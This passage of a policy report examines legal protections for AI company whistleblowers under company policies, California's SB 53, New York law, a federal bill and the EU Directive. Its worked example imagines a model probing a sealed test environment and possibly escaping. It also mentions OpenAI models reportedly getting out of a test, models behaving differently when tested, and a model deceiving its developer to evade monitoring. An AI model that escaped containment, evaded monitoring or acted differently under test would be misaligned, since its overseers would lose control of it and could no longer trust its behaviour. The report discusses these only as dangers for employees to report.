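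The companies without a published policy do disclose some information about reporting. Google's code of conduct lists reporting channels and forbids retaliation against employees and outside staff. Meta's code refers to a whistleblower policy that the public cannot access. Meta is also drafting a procedure for AI risks under which every report would eventually reach the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk, among others. They could act on concerns, but an employee who objects to a decision by the chief AI officer might hesitate to use the procedure. xAI has said only that its staff are protected when they report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies. Neither AIWI's campaign nor the index rates Microsoft, but the Future of Life Institute names it as a large company that publishes annual whistleblowing statistics.

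Google and xAI have also signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to METR (2026). The code gives publishing the whistleblower policy on a company's website as an example of how to make it available to staff, so a company can comply without making the policy public.

### How good the policies are

The index scores each company from 0 to 10 on 29 features of a good policy, drawn largely from international standards and the EU's whistleblowing directive. The table shows overall averages and the 2026 scores for some of the features that matter most when the normal process fails. The earlier averages come from the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025).

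| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, November 2025 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Average, July 2026 | 5.4 | 5.7 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Independent person receives reports | 3 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Separate channel for complaints about executives | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Feedback within three months | 10 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Right to appeal | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
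| Protection for going to the media as a last resort | 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

These scores are rough. The index gives OpenAI no credit for anonymous two-way communication, though OpenAI's policy plainly offers it, and full marks for a separate channel for complaints about executives, which AIWI could not find in the same document. The second disagreement probably arises because the index also counts companies' answers to a private survey. Google's high marks rest largely on its survey answers, and outsiders have no published policy to check them against. Meta's average more than doubled after it first answered the survey, so part of that rise may reflect better disclosure rather than a change in how it treats staff.

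A company with a good policy can still be hostile to people who criticize it. Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director, from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, and she faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. The index's recommendations to Meta describe its policy scores as reasonable but undermined by that enforcement.

The safety frameworks that staff would accuse a company of breaking are often vague. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They counted risk culture as part of risk governance, where the median score was 20 per cent. A company that copied the best practice of each of its peers would have scored 75 per cent. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero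 for involving internal auditors. The study measures written commitments, so a company with an open culture but a thin document would score badly. Vague commitments still matter to an employee who reports a concern, for example through Anthropic's channel. If the wording is that a company "may consider" pausing, the employee will struggle to show that failing to pause broke the framework.

### Why staff avoid channels that work

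Some employees will keep quiet even when a reporting channel is well designed. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) consider having an outside firm check whether a company follows its own safety framework. They think employees may tell these reviewers about problems they have kept from senior management, but they list self-censorship by employees among the obstacles.

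The same outside review could easily encourage employees to speak frankly and also discourage them. The reviewer has no say over anyone's promotion, but the company pays the reviewer, and its managers would normally receive a detailed report. Homewood and colleagues also recommend security measures such as logging which files reviewers open and escorting them on site, and they expect legal teams may need to monitor what reviewers see. These precautions make sense when a reviewer could leak valuable secrets, but an employee might still conclude that the company will be able to work out who said what.

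AI insiders who commented anonymously to AIWI described similar worries about ordinary channels. One found it uncomfortable even to ask how the company's procedures worked. Another expected that using them would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation". A former insider said that managers automatically learned when someone had taken training on internal whistleblowing. AIWI is a campaigning organisation, and these comments can't show how common such fears are, but a written promise would do little to remove any of them.

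Employees who fear internal channels can also point to research, cited by AIWI, finding that people who reported internally account for more than 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. On its own, this doesn't show that internal reporting is riskier, because most whistleblowers report internally. If three-quarters do, as among the SEC's award winners, internal reporters are about three times as likely as others to end up in a retaliation case: (0.90 ÷ 0.75) ÷ (0.10 ÷ 0.25) = 3. If nine in ten do, the risks are equal. Award winners are an unusual group, so the true ratio is uncertain. There is still reason to expect some difference, because an employer can't punish a report it doesn't know about.

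### Taking a concern to government

OpenAI's policy allows staff to contact outside authorities at any time without telling the company. But OpenAI (2026) still bars current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects.

**Congress** can hold hearings, demand documents and change the law, but it can't order a company to withdraw a model. It has responded to AI insiders several times, usually after press coverage. A Senate investigation followed the August 2025 revelation of Meta's rules on chatbots and children. Members of Congress also made a formal inquiry after Google pushed out Timnit Gebru.

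**State attorneys general** can investigate companies and sue them under state law. After the same revelation about Meta, 44 of them wrote to AI companies, according to AIWI. California's attorney general runs a hotline, and OpenAI directs staff to it if they want to report potentially catastrophic safety issues. California can fine a large developer that breaks its own safety framework up to $1 million per violation, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. No attorney general appears to have announced action on an AI insider's report to the hotline.

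**The SEC** can punish companies for misleading investors and pay people whose information leads to a successful case. A safety concern falls within its remit only if the company has also misled investors. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, describes reduced SEC enforcement and lower whistleblower awards, although regulators still give priority to conduct involving AI. The Dodd-Frank Act, the main financial whistleblower law, doesn't protect someone who reports only inside the company, because the Supreme Court has ruled that they must also report to the SEC. The 2024 complaint about OpenAI's exit agreements has led to no public enforcement.

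Other agencies have sometimes mattered more. According to AIWI, Lukasz Krupski's reports to US regulators contributed to Tesla's recall of two million vehicles. This is probably the clearest case of a regulator acting on an insider's warning about an automated system. Shane Jones took his concerns about Microsoft's image generator to the Senate and the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. Microsoft updated some safety features but kept the product on the market, and AIWI records no enforcement by the commission.

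**The European AI Office**, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened a secure tool for anonymous reports in November 2025. According to METR, the EU's rules bind any company that trains a model with more than 10^25 computing operations and deploys it in the EU, so a researcher in San Francisco may well have something relevant to report. Companies that sign the EU code must give the office their safety frameworks, which lets officials compare an insider's account with what the company promised. Enforcement of these rules began in August 2026. So far there is no public case of the office acting on a report sent through the tool.

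The lack of known results is only weak evidence that these routes fail. Regulators often keep reports and investigations confidential, while press stories are public. All 16 of AIWI's anonymous cases came through journalists, and a list built from public sources would miss a confidential complaint to an agency. Employees choosing a route can also see what the press achieved but have little idea what regulators did.

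### Independent help

Several organisations help employees before they choose a route. AIWI connects AI insiders with pro bono lawyers and offers grants towards their defence. Its partners include Psst, which supports technology whistleblowers, and The Signals Network, which urges people to seek legal advice early even if they plan to stay anonymous. The National Whistleblower Center, a US non-profit, generally advises people to avoid internal channels, especially where company lawyers handle the reports. That advice suits clear fraud better than a disagreement about testing, which colleagues could often settle in a meeting and which regulators may have no power to settle.

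Lawyers can explain what is safe to disclose, but they usually can't tell a researcher whether a technical worry is justified. AIWI's Third Opinion service is meant to fill this gap. An employee submits a question anonymously through a secure platform, leaving out confidential information, and works with AIWI to choose experts to answer it. A tester might ask, for instance, whether it is concerning that a model behaves differently when it detects a test, without naming the model or sharing any results. The tester could learn that the problem is well understood, or that it deserves a formal report. However, the experts' answer can only be as specific as the question, and the details needed to settle the matter are often confidential.

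## United States law and the bills before Congress

The United States has no general law protecting whistleblowers in private companies. Congress has passed separate statutes for particular industries and subjects, such as railway safety and food processing, and none of them is about AI. As LawAI explains, a worker not covered by a federal statute has to rely on state law or on judge-made exceptions to at-will employment. An AI employee's protection therefore depends on where they work, who pays them, whom they tell and, most of all, whether the company has broken a law.

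### A warning before anything has happened

Suppose an evaluator works in California for a frontier AI company, testing new models on computers that should have no connection to the internet. In the latest tests, a model kept probing the barriers, and the evaluator now believes the model could get out and break into other organisations' systems. It has not got out, and the company has broken no law. OpenAI models got out of a test in roughly this way in July 2026, but this evaluator would be giving a warning beforehand, when it could do the most good but would be hardest to prove.

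The evaluator could tell a manager, a government body or a newspaper. The table shows whether each law would protect the evaluator if the company then retaliated.

| Law | Manager | Government body | Newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code section 1102.5 | No | No | No |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, if the danger is catastrophic | Yes, if the danger is catastrophic | No |
| New York Labor Law section 740 (if the job were there) | Probably | Probably, but usually only after telling the employer | No |
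| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Only if the company misled shareholders | Only if the company misled shareholders | No |
| Dodd-Frank Act | No | Only a report to the SEC about securities violations | No |
| National Labor Relations Act | Only for joint action over working conditions | Only for joint action over working conditions | Only for joint action over working conditions |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Probably, if the company has responded badly | Probably, if the company has responded badly | No |

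Even where one of these laws covers the disclosure, the company can still dismiss the evaluator, who must then bring a case. None of these laws requires anyone to fix the test environment.

### California's general law

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code covers employees in every industry. According to Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.5*, an employer may not adopt a rule that stops an employee from giving information to a government or law enforcement agency, to a manager, or to a colleague with authority to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. The section applies even when reporting is part of the employee's job. This matters for AI evaluators, whose employers might otherwise argue that a worrying test report was ordinary work.

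The evaluator has no violation to report. The reasonable cause standard protects someone who is wrong about the facts, but the evaluator doesn't believe the company has broken any law. Section 1102.5 also covers unsafe working conditions, according to a notice to staff from CSUDH, a California state university, but a model that reaches the internet is not obviously a hazard to people in the office. If the company dismissed the evaluator for writing a memo to a manager, the section would probably offer no protection.

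Section 1102.5 has become more useful to AI employees since January 2026, when SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, made more conduct illegal. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. The framework must cover risks from models used only internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. If a company promises in its framework that a second team will inspect the test environment before each run, and then skips the inspection, it has broken state law and any employee can report it under section 1102.5, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. Employees can also report the company for making a materially misleading public statement about catastrophic risk, or for failing to report a serious incident to the state within 15 days.

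An evaluator with a concern should therefore read the company's framework before writing the memo. Reporting that the company has broken a specific promise gives the evaluator much firmer protection than reporting a prediction, even a well-founded one. But companies write these frameworks themselves, and a vague framework contains few promises specific enough to be clearly broken.

### What SB 53 adds

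The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also protects some reports of danger when the company has broken no law. This is the part that fits the test case, and it has several conditions.

The employer has to be a "frontier developer", meaning one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A "large" frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. In January 2026 LawAI could identify only xAI and OpenAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. The list has probably grown since, but companies seldom publish how much computing power they used, so some employees may not know whether the law covers their employer.

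The evaluator must also be a "covered employee", one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These include a loss of control that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that raises catastrophic risk. Someone who tests whether models can escape almost certainly qualifies, but the status of their colleagues is less clear. LawAI notes that a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might cover only the safety team, or only part of it. An engineer who notices the hole in the test environment could therefore have no protection for reporting it, even though the evaluator would. The law does not cover contractors unless a court decides that they are really employees.

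The hardest condition to meet concerns the size of the danger. The evaluator needs reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a "specific and substantial danger" to people's health or safety, and that the danger comes from a catastrophic risk. The law defines that risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will, in a single incident, materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve one of the following: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading the control of its developer or user.

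A breakout fits the last of these kinds, and a break-in at another company probably fits the cyberattack category too. The $1 billion damage threshold is harder to meet, because breaking into a software company's servers could be a serious crime and still cause far less damage than that. The evaluator would need a credible account of what might follow, such as the model reaching hospital or payment systems. A fall in share prices wouldn't count, because the law excludes lost equity value from the damage.

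The statute sets no minimum probability, which leads to odd results. Suppose one model has a 1 per cent chance of causing 1,000 deaths, and another is almost certain to injure 50 people. The expected number of victims is 10 in the first case and about 50 in the second. An evaluator might be protected for warning about the first, if a court accepts that a 1 per cent risk is "material", but could have no protection for warning about the second, because the harm must affect more than 50 people. The single-incident rule causes a similar problem. LawAI gives the example of a model that threatens hundreds of lives through separate events at different times, a risk that might never count.

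A high bar limits the law to people who can judge such risks and to harms that nobody could dismiss as a difference of opinion. It also makes it harder to turn every dispute over testing into a lawsuit. LawAI wrote of an earlier draft that its sponsors had clearly aimed to avoid controversy. The drawback is that the evaluator has to estimate a catastrophe's size before knowing whether it is safe to speak, and an employee who is unsure will often wait.

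### Whom the evaluator can tell in California

SB 53 protects reports of danger made to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. It does not name the state's Office of Emergency Services as a protected recipient of these reports, although that office receives incident reports from companies and the public. The evaluator could safely tell the office about a breach of the law, because section 1102.5 covers reports to any government agency, but the Attorney General is the safer choice for a warning about a danger that breaks no law.

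Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel. The person who reports should receive a monthly update on the investigation, and the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors every quarter, except any whom the report accuses. These requirements go further than OpenAI's process for safety concerns, which sets no deadline. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. LawAI notes that an employee who reports in good faith on thin evidence and is later identified could have used the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53.

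If the company retaliates, the rules of proof favour the employee. The evaluator has to show that the report was probably a contributing factor in the dismissal. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed the evaluator anyway for legitimate reasons. These rules could decide a disputed dismissal such as those at OpenAI, where a stated reason and a grievance may both have played a part. A judge can also order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether a dismissal would frighten other employees into silence.

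The financial threat to the company is small. LawAI puts the state penalty for retaliation at up to $10,000 a violation, which a company with $500 million in revenue takes in roughly every ten minutes. A successful lawsuit could cost more. LawAI reads the law as giving whistleblowers the usual Labor Code remedies, including damages. Alexis Ronickher and Isabel Rothberg, two whistleblower lawyers, complain in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026) that the act does not explicitly authorise compensation for economic harm or distress. Both may be right, since the new section mentions only lawyers' fees and injunctions but preserves every remedy available under other state laws. The first court to hear such a case will have to settle whether whistleblowers can recover damages.

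The evaluator also can't be sure the Attorney General will act. LawAI sees no clear mandate for the office to intervene if the company has broken no law. The office may pass the report to the legislature, the governor or federal agencies, but the report is exempt from public records requests. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymised information each year about the reports it has reviewed, which should give the first official indication of how many AI employees use this route.

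### New York and Illinois

Some states protect employees who warn of danger even when the danger is not catastrophic. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, covers an employee who reasonably believes that an activity, policy or practice of the employer "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if the employer has broken no law. It also covers former employees and individual contractors, and it protects people who object to a dangerous practice or refuse to take part in it. An AI evaluator in New York who refused to run a test they reasonably believed posed such a danger could rely on this protection.

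A New York employee who wants to report a problem to a government body must usually first make a good-faith effort to notify a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable chance to correct it. There are several exceptions, such as when the danger is imminent and serious, or when the employee reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and won't act. The eligible government bodies include Congress, state legislatures, elected local councils, courts and agencies, a much wider choice than SB 53 offers.

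The evaluator would still have to show that the danger is specific and that it threatens public health or safety. An employer could argue that a break-in at a software company threatens only data and money. That argument would be weaker if the evaluator could point to a plausible route from the test environment to a system such as a hospital network. The employee has two years to sue. Remedies include reinstatement, lost pay and, if the retaliation was wilful, punitive damages, but a court may make the employee pay the employer's legal costs if the claim had no basis.

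New York also has its own frontier safety law, the RAISE Act. It helps whistleblowers in the same indirect way as California's framework rules, by creating new legal duties. Section 740 protects employees who report a breach of any state law, including those duties. Illinois, according to LawAI, protects any employee with a good-faith belief that the employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. Under either state's standard, the evaluator would not have to show a risk to more than 50 people. But most frontier AI companies are headquartered in California, and their staff there will rarely be able to use another state's employment law.

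### Federal laws on fraud, contracts and secrets

Federal whistleblower law applies mainly when a safety problem is also a financial one. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud against shareholders or breaches of SEC rules to a manager, a federal agency or Congress. If a listed company had told investors that it tested every model in a sealed environment, an evaluator who knew that the seal was broken and reported it might be protected. The report wouldn't qualify without such a misleading statement. The Dodd-Frank Act protects only people who have reported to the SEC, so it doesn't cover an employee who has only written an internal memo.

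Courts and officials read Sarbanes-Oxley narrowly in its early years. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, report that the Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary of the listed company. Congress extended the act to subsidiaries in 2010, and in 2014 the Supreme Court held that it also covers employees of a listed company's contractors. Anyone drafting an AI law faces a similar risk, since hundreds of people lost their claims over a definition that had seemed obvious to legislators.

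SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating with the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. Gitau and colleagues stress that the SEC does not have to show that the agreement stopped anyone. The 2024 complaint about OpenAI's exit agreements was based on this rule. It would let the evaluator ignore a confidentiality agreement when writing to the SEC about misled investors, but it does not cover a letter to the Attorney General about a weak test environment.

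The evaluator may also face a trade secret claim. The federal immunity, section 1833(b) of title 18 of the U.S. Code, doesn't cover the test case because it requires a suspected violation of law. SB 53 makes a contract unenforceable to the extent that it blocks a protected report, and it forbids retaliation, but it contains no immunity from trade secret claims. A judge might well treat a lawsuit over a report to the Attorney General as retaliation, though the statute doesn't settle the question. To reduce the legal risk, a cautious evaluator would describe the danger without explaining how the model works, but this would make the warning harder for an official to assess.

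### Going to a newspaper

None of the whistleblower statutes in force would protect the evaluator for telling a journalist. Section 1107.1 of SB 53 bans contracts that prevent disclosure to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. It also bans contracts that prevent disclosures protected under section 1102.5, whose listed recipients are also officials and people inside the company. The text does not support Ronickher and Rothberg's claim that SB 53 bans confidentiality agreements that would bar employees from speaking publicly. An employee who relied on their article and called a reporter could be fired and then lose the lawsuit over it.

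In 2011, the federal appeals court that covers California held that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act doesn't protect disclosures to the media. It ruled against two Boeing auditors who had given a Seattle newspaper information about weak computer controls. The constitutional right to free speech doesn't protect such employees either, because it restrains the government, not private employers.

Government employees have more protection than private employees. Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, told a reporter that his agency planned to remove marshals from some long flights during a terrorism alert, and in 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the Whistleblower Protection Act could protect him. The act could also protect an evaluator who tests models for a federal agency and warns the press of a substantial and specific danger, if no statute prohibits the disclosure and the information is not classified.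 It does not cover an evaluator at a private company, even one who has seen the same test results.

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives private employees some protection for talking to the press, but its purpose is to protect employees who act together over their pay and working conditions, whether or not they belong to a union. It does not cover managers or independent contractors. If several evaluators told a newspaper that their company was making them run dangerous tests on 80-hour weeks, the act might protect them. One evaluator warning of danger to the public would have a much weaker claim, because that person would be acting alone and not complaining about the job. Even a group risks losing protection if it attacks the employer's product. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets about the poor quality of their station's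 programmes without mentioning their dispute over pay and conditions.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, S.1792 in the Senate with a companion bill, H.R.3460, in the House, would create the first federal protection written for people who work on AI. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, regardless of the size of the company or model. Its definition of AI includes almost any system that learns from data, except common commercial products with AI built in, such as word processors.

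The bill protects reports on two subjects. An "AI security vulnerability" is a lapse in security that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology by theft or other means. An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law in developing, deploying or using AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. In each case, the person reporting needs only a reasonable belief. The reference to national security helps the evaluator, because a model that can break into other organisations' computers is easier to describe as a danger to national security than to public health.

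The bill's wording about an appropriate response makes protection uncertain in the test case. It protects reports of a failure to deal with a danger, but the evaluator's first message to a manager would report only the danger itself. The company wouldn't yet have had a chance to respond. A court could still protect the evaluator by finding that the weak test environment was itself the failure, or that dismissing the evaluator was. But it is strange for protection to be least certain when everyone agrees that an employee should speak up. If the company replied by adding an alarm to the test environment, its lawyers could argue that it had responded appropriately, and the evaluator would have to prove otherwise.

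Gitau and colleagues make a similar criticism. They say no other federal whistleblower law requires this second element, and that courts would need years to work out what it means. They want Congress to delete it and protect any report of a substantial and specific danger, the wording that has applied to federal employees for three decades. The second element may have been added because a company that has already fixed a problem has some reason to complain if an employee still takes it to Congress. A requirement to tell the employer first, with exceptions like New York's, would meet that concern and burden the employee much less.

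Protected reports can go to a regulator or law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, any member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to deal with the problem. The list doesn't include the press, so the bill would improve the evaluator's position when reporting within the company or to government but wouldn't change it when speaking to a newspaper.

An employee who suffers retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor, and could seek a jury trial in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. The burden of proof would be the same as in SB 53, which favors the employee. The remedies would be reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and damages that include legal costs. No contract could waive these rights, and a forced arbitration clause could not keep the case out of court. The bill is stronger than California's law in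 several ways, most obviously in protecting contractors and people who warn of harms short of a catastrophe.

### Equity, outside testers and silencing contracts

Gitau and colleagues, who work for AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, a think tank, want the bill to pass, preferably with changes. Their proposals show how a law modelled on those for other industries can fail to address conditions specific to AI companies.

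The bill doubles "back pay" without specifying whether that includes equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic engineers, with 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. They think the bill probably allows a claim for lost shares, but courts have treated such losses as speculative, and a California court has held that stock options are not wages.

Suppose the invented researcher, who earned $300,000 a year and was due $800,000 in shares over two years, wins a case 18 months after dismissal. Lost salary comes to $450,000, which doubles to $900,000. If the shares that would have vested in that time also count, they add $600,000, which doubles to $1.2 million. The total is then $2.1 million before interest and any earnings from a new job, and more than half of that total depends on a word that the bill doesn't define. The amendment would explicitly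 add equity and "equity-like compensation".

Independent organisations often evaluate a company's models before release, sometimes in unpaid partnerships. The bill defines an employer as someone who pays for work, so a tester whose organisation is unpaid has no protection if the AI company withdraws access after an unwelcome report. If the evaluator in the test case worked for such an organisation, they would probably have no claim against the developer under either SB 53 or the bill, even though they would know just as much about the danger. The amendment would cover anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement, and would treat a company that can influence a tester's work as an employer for this purpose.

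The bill's rule on contracts applies only after an employee has come forward, when it stops the company from using an agreement to defeat the claim. Gitau and colleagues propose a ban, modelled on Rule 21F-17, on imposing any confidentiality or non-disparagement term that an employee could reasonably understand as forbidding a protected report. This seems the most valuable of their amendments, given GAO's finding that people obey agreements no court would enforce. It would have applied to OpenAI's exit terms from the day the company wrote them, though it would not have covered the public criticism Kokotajlo wanted to make.

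Their other proposals would:

- protect reports of breaches of state AI laws
- protect staff who refuse to carry out an order they reasonably believe to be unlawful
- presume that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation, unless the employer proves otherwise
- let a visa holder stay and work in the country while a case is pending
- fine a company up to 1 per cent of its worldwide revenue for each act of retaliation, and make deliberate retaliation a crime

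The most controversial proposal would protect public disclosures, including those to the press, if an earlier report had not led to adequate action within a reasonable time, if the employee reasonably believed that the danger was imminent and serious, or if reporting would be futile or lead to retaliation or the hiding of evidence. It would not cover classified information. Gitau and colleagues call legal protection for employees who go directly to the public unprecedented in the United States. This is broadly true of private companies but overlooks federal employees like MacLean.

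Under this amendment, the evaluator could go to a newspaper once the company had ignored the memo for long enough. But the last condition is very loose, because retaliation is common enough that many employees could reasonably expect it and so skip every other channel. An opponent could fairly say that the exception would leave little of the rule in effect.

### Paying whistleblowers

Another way to encourage reports is to pay for them. The SEC gives a whistleblower between 10 and 30 per cent of the money it collects when original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) notes that the AI bill offers no such reward. It also points to the False Claims Act, which pays people who expose fraud against the government. An evaluator might use that act if the company sold a model to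 a federal agency and lied about how the model was tested.

An award programme for AI that paid a share of penalties would offer nothing for the most important warnings, because they produce no penalties. If the company in the test case has broken no law, there is no fine to share. Where a company has broken the law, the fines may be too small for an award to cover the employee's losses. California's maximum fine of $1 million for each breach of a safety framework would yield an award of $100,000 to $300,000 at SEC rates of 10 to 30 per cent, much less than the $800,000 in unvested shares that the hypothetical researcher stands to lose.

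Larger fines would allow larger awards. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, the 1 per cent fine that Gitau and colleagues propose would be $50 million, and a whistleblower's share at the SEC's rates would be between $5 million and $15 million. They don't propose sharing the fine, however, and because it is for retaliation, sharing it would reward only whistleblowers who had suffered retaliation.

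Rewards might also distort what people report. An employee who expects a share of a fine has a reason to report a provable breach rather than a vague but serious danger, and perhaps to wait until a small breach becomes a large one. This matters more in AI than in accounting fraud, because a delay could allow the harm that the warning was meant to prevent. Compensating employees for lost equity, as the back-pay amendment would, seems better suited to safety concerns because it restores much of what they lose by speaking up without rewarding them for waiting.

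### Where the bills stand

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, introduced the Senate bill on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It went to the Senate's health, education, labour and pensions committee. Grassley's office reported in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, had written to the committee's chairman in support.

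In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips debate and a recorded vote but fails if a single senator objects. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500, so the attempt did not succeed. Supporters have also offered a version as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation act, which often carries unrelated measures. If neither route produces a law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

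The next Congress may be friendlier. Democrats will hold a majority of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The roundup also reports that the shape of AI legislation is still unclear and that incoming committee leaders are already defending their jurisdictions, though the whistleblower bill has sponsors in both parties.

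Legal 500 does not say who stopped the bill in September or why, and organised opposition seems to have been mild. LawAI observed in 2025 that whistleblower protection had proved less controversial than other AI regulation, even among industry figures who usually oppose new rules. There are still reasonable objections to the text. The bill defines AI widely and has no size threshold, so it would apply to a small firm that writes scheduling software as well as to OpenAI, and the small firm may not learn of the "substantial and specific danger" standard until it receives a complaint. Companies also worry about their secrets, but the bill protects only a "lawful act" of reporting and grants no trade secret immunity, so an employer could argue that an employee who handed over technical details about a lawful danger had lost the bill's protection. Finally, an employer may fear that a researcher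 who loses an argument about testing will call the issue a danger and become hard to dismiss. The requirement of a specific danger limits this risk, though a company would still have to pay lawyers to establish that the danger was vague.

### The proposal to override state law

The Great American AI Act could matter as much to the evaluator as the whistleblower bill. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it as a 269-page discussion draft in June 2026. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), it would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents to federal regulators, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. In return, it would for three years override, or pre-empt, state laws on how companies develop AI models. Civil society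 groups, AI safety advocates and labour organisations objected to the pre-emption. Obernolte also co-sponsors the whistleblower bill in the House.

The draft has since become 11 separate bills. In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none had reached the House floor. The safety rules are in the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte hoped it would get a committee hearing in November and said the pieces could be recombined for a vote in December. Trahan's office said the package would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, while general state laws, such as those on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights, would survive.

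It is unclear how this would affect SB 53's whistleblower protection. That protection is in California's Labor Code, separate from the rules on safety frameworks, so a court might treat it as employment law and leave it in force. But because it applies only to frontier developers and catastrophic AI risks, a court might instead treat it as a law about developing AI and strike it down with the rest. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

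Section 1102.5 would almost certainly survive pre-emption, since it covers every industry and protects reports of federal as well as state violations. If Congress replaced California's safety frameworks with federal ones, an employee in California could report a breach of the federal rules under it. The evaluator in the test case would lose the most, having no breach to report. Pre-emption could remove the only California statute that covers a warning about a danger that breaks no law, unless Congress also passed the whistleblower bill.

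## European and British law on going public

If the evaluator in the test case talked to a newspaper, none of the American statutes would protect them. European and British law protect some disclosures to the press under certain conditions, but they differ in how they treat a danger that breaks no rule.

### What the EU Directive protects

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, usually called the Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum standards that member states had to write into their own law by December 2021. An employee therefore sues under a national statute, which may give more protection than the Directive requires.

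The Directive covers almost anyone who learns of a breach through work. It names employees, self-employed people, shareholders, directors, volunteers, unpaid trainees and subcontractors' staff, and also covers former workers and job applicants who learned of a breach during recruitment. Its examples of retaliation include blacklisting across an industry and ending a contract for services early. An outside tester whose organisation evaluates a model for free would have a good claim to be covered, though the American bill leaves such testers out.

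The Directive is much narrower about what such a person can report. A "breach" must be unlawful under EU rules in certain areas, such as product safety, privacy and network security, or must defeat the purpose of those rules. A reasonable suspicion is enough, and the breach need not have happened yet if it is "very likely" to occur. The Directive therefore protects people who report predictions, but only predictions that someone will break or undermine an EU rule.

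Every company with at least 50 workers must run an internal reporting channel. The company has seven days to acknowledge a report and then up to three months to tell the employee what it has done or plans to do. A public authority must also acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. Employees can go straight to the authority, whereas New York usually requires them to go to the company first.

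An employee who alleges retaliation under the Directive has to show only that they made a protected report and then suffered some harm. The court presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had "duly justified grounds". California's SB 53 requires the employee to show first that the report probably contributed to the dismissal, but it then requires clear and convincing evidence from the employer, which the Directive does not.

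The Directive also overrides confidentiality agreements. People who meet its conditions are not liable for breaking any restriction on disclosure if they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. They may lawfully disclose trade secrets, even in public, whereas the American immunity covers only confidential disclosures to officials and lawyers. No contract, including a forced arbitration clause, can waive the Directive's rights.

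The word "necessary" limits this protection. An evaluator could describe a flaw in the test environment, but publishing the model's weights to prove the flaw exists would exceed that limit. The Directive also would not have protected Daniel Kokotajlo's general criticism of OpenAI, because an opinion about a company is not information about a breach.

### When the Directive allows a public disclosure

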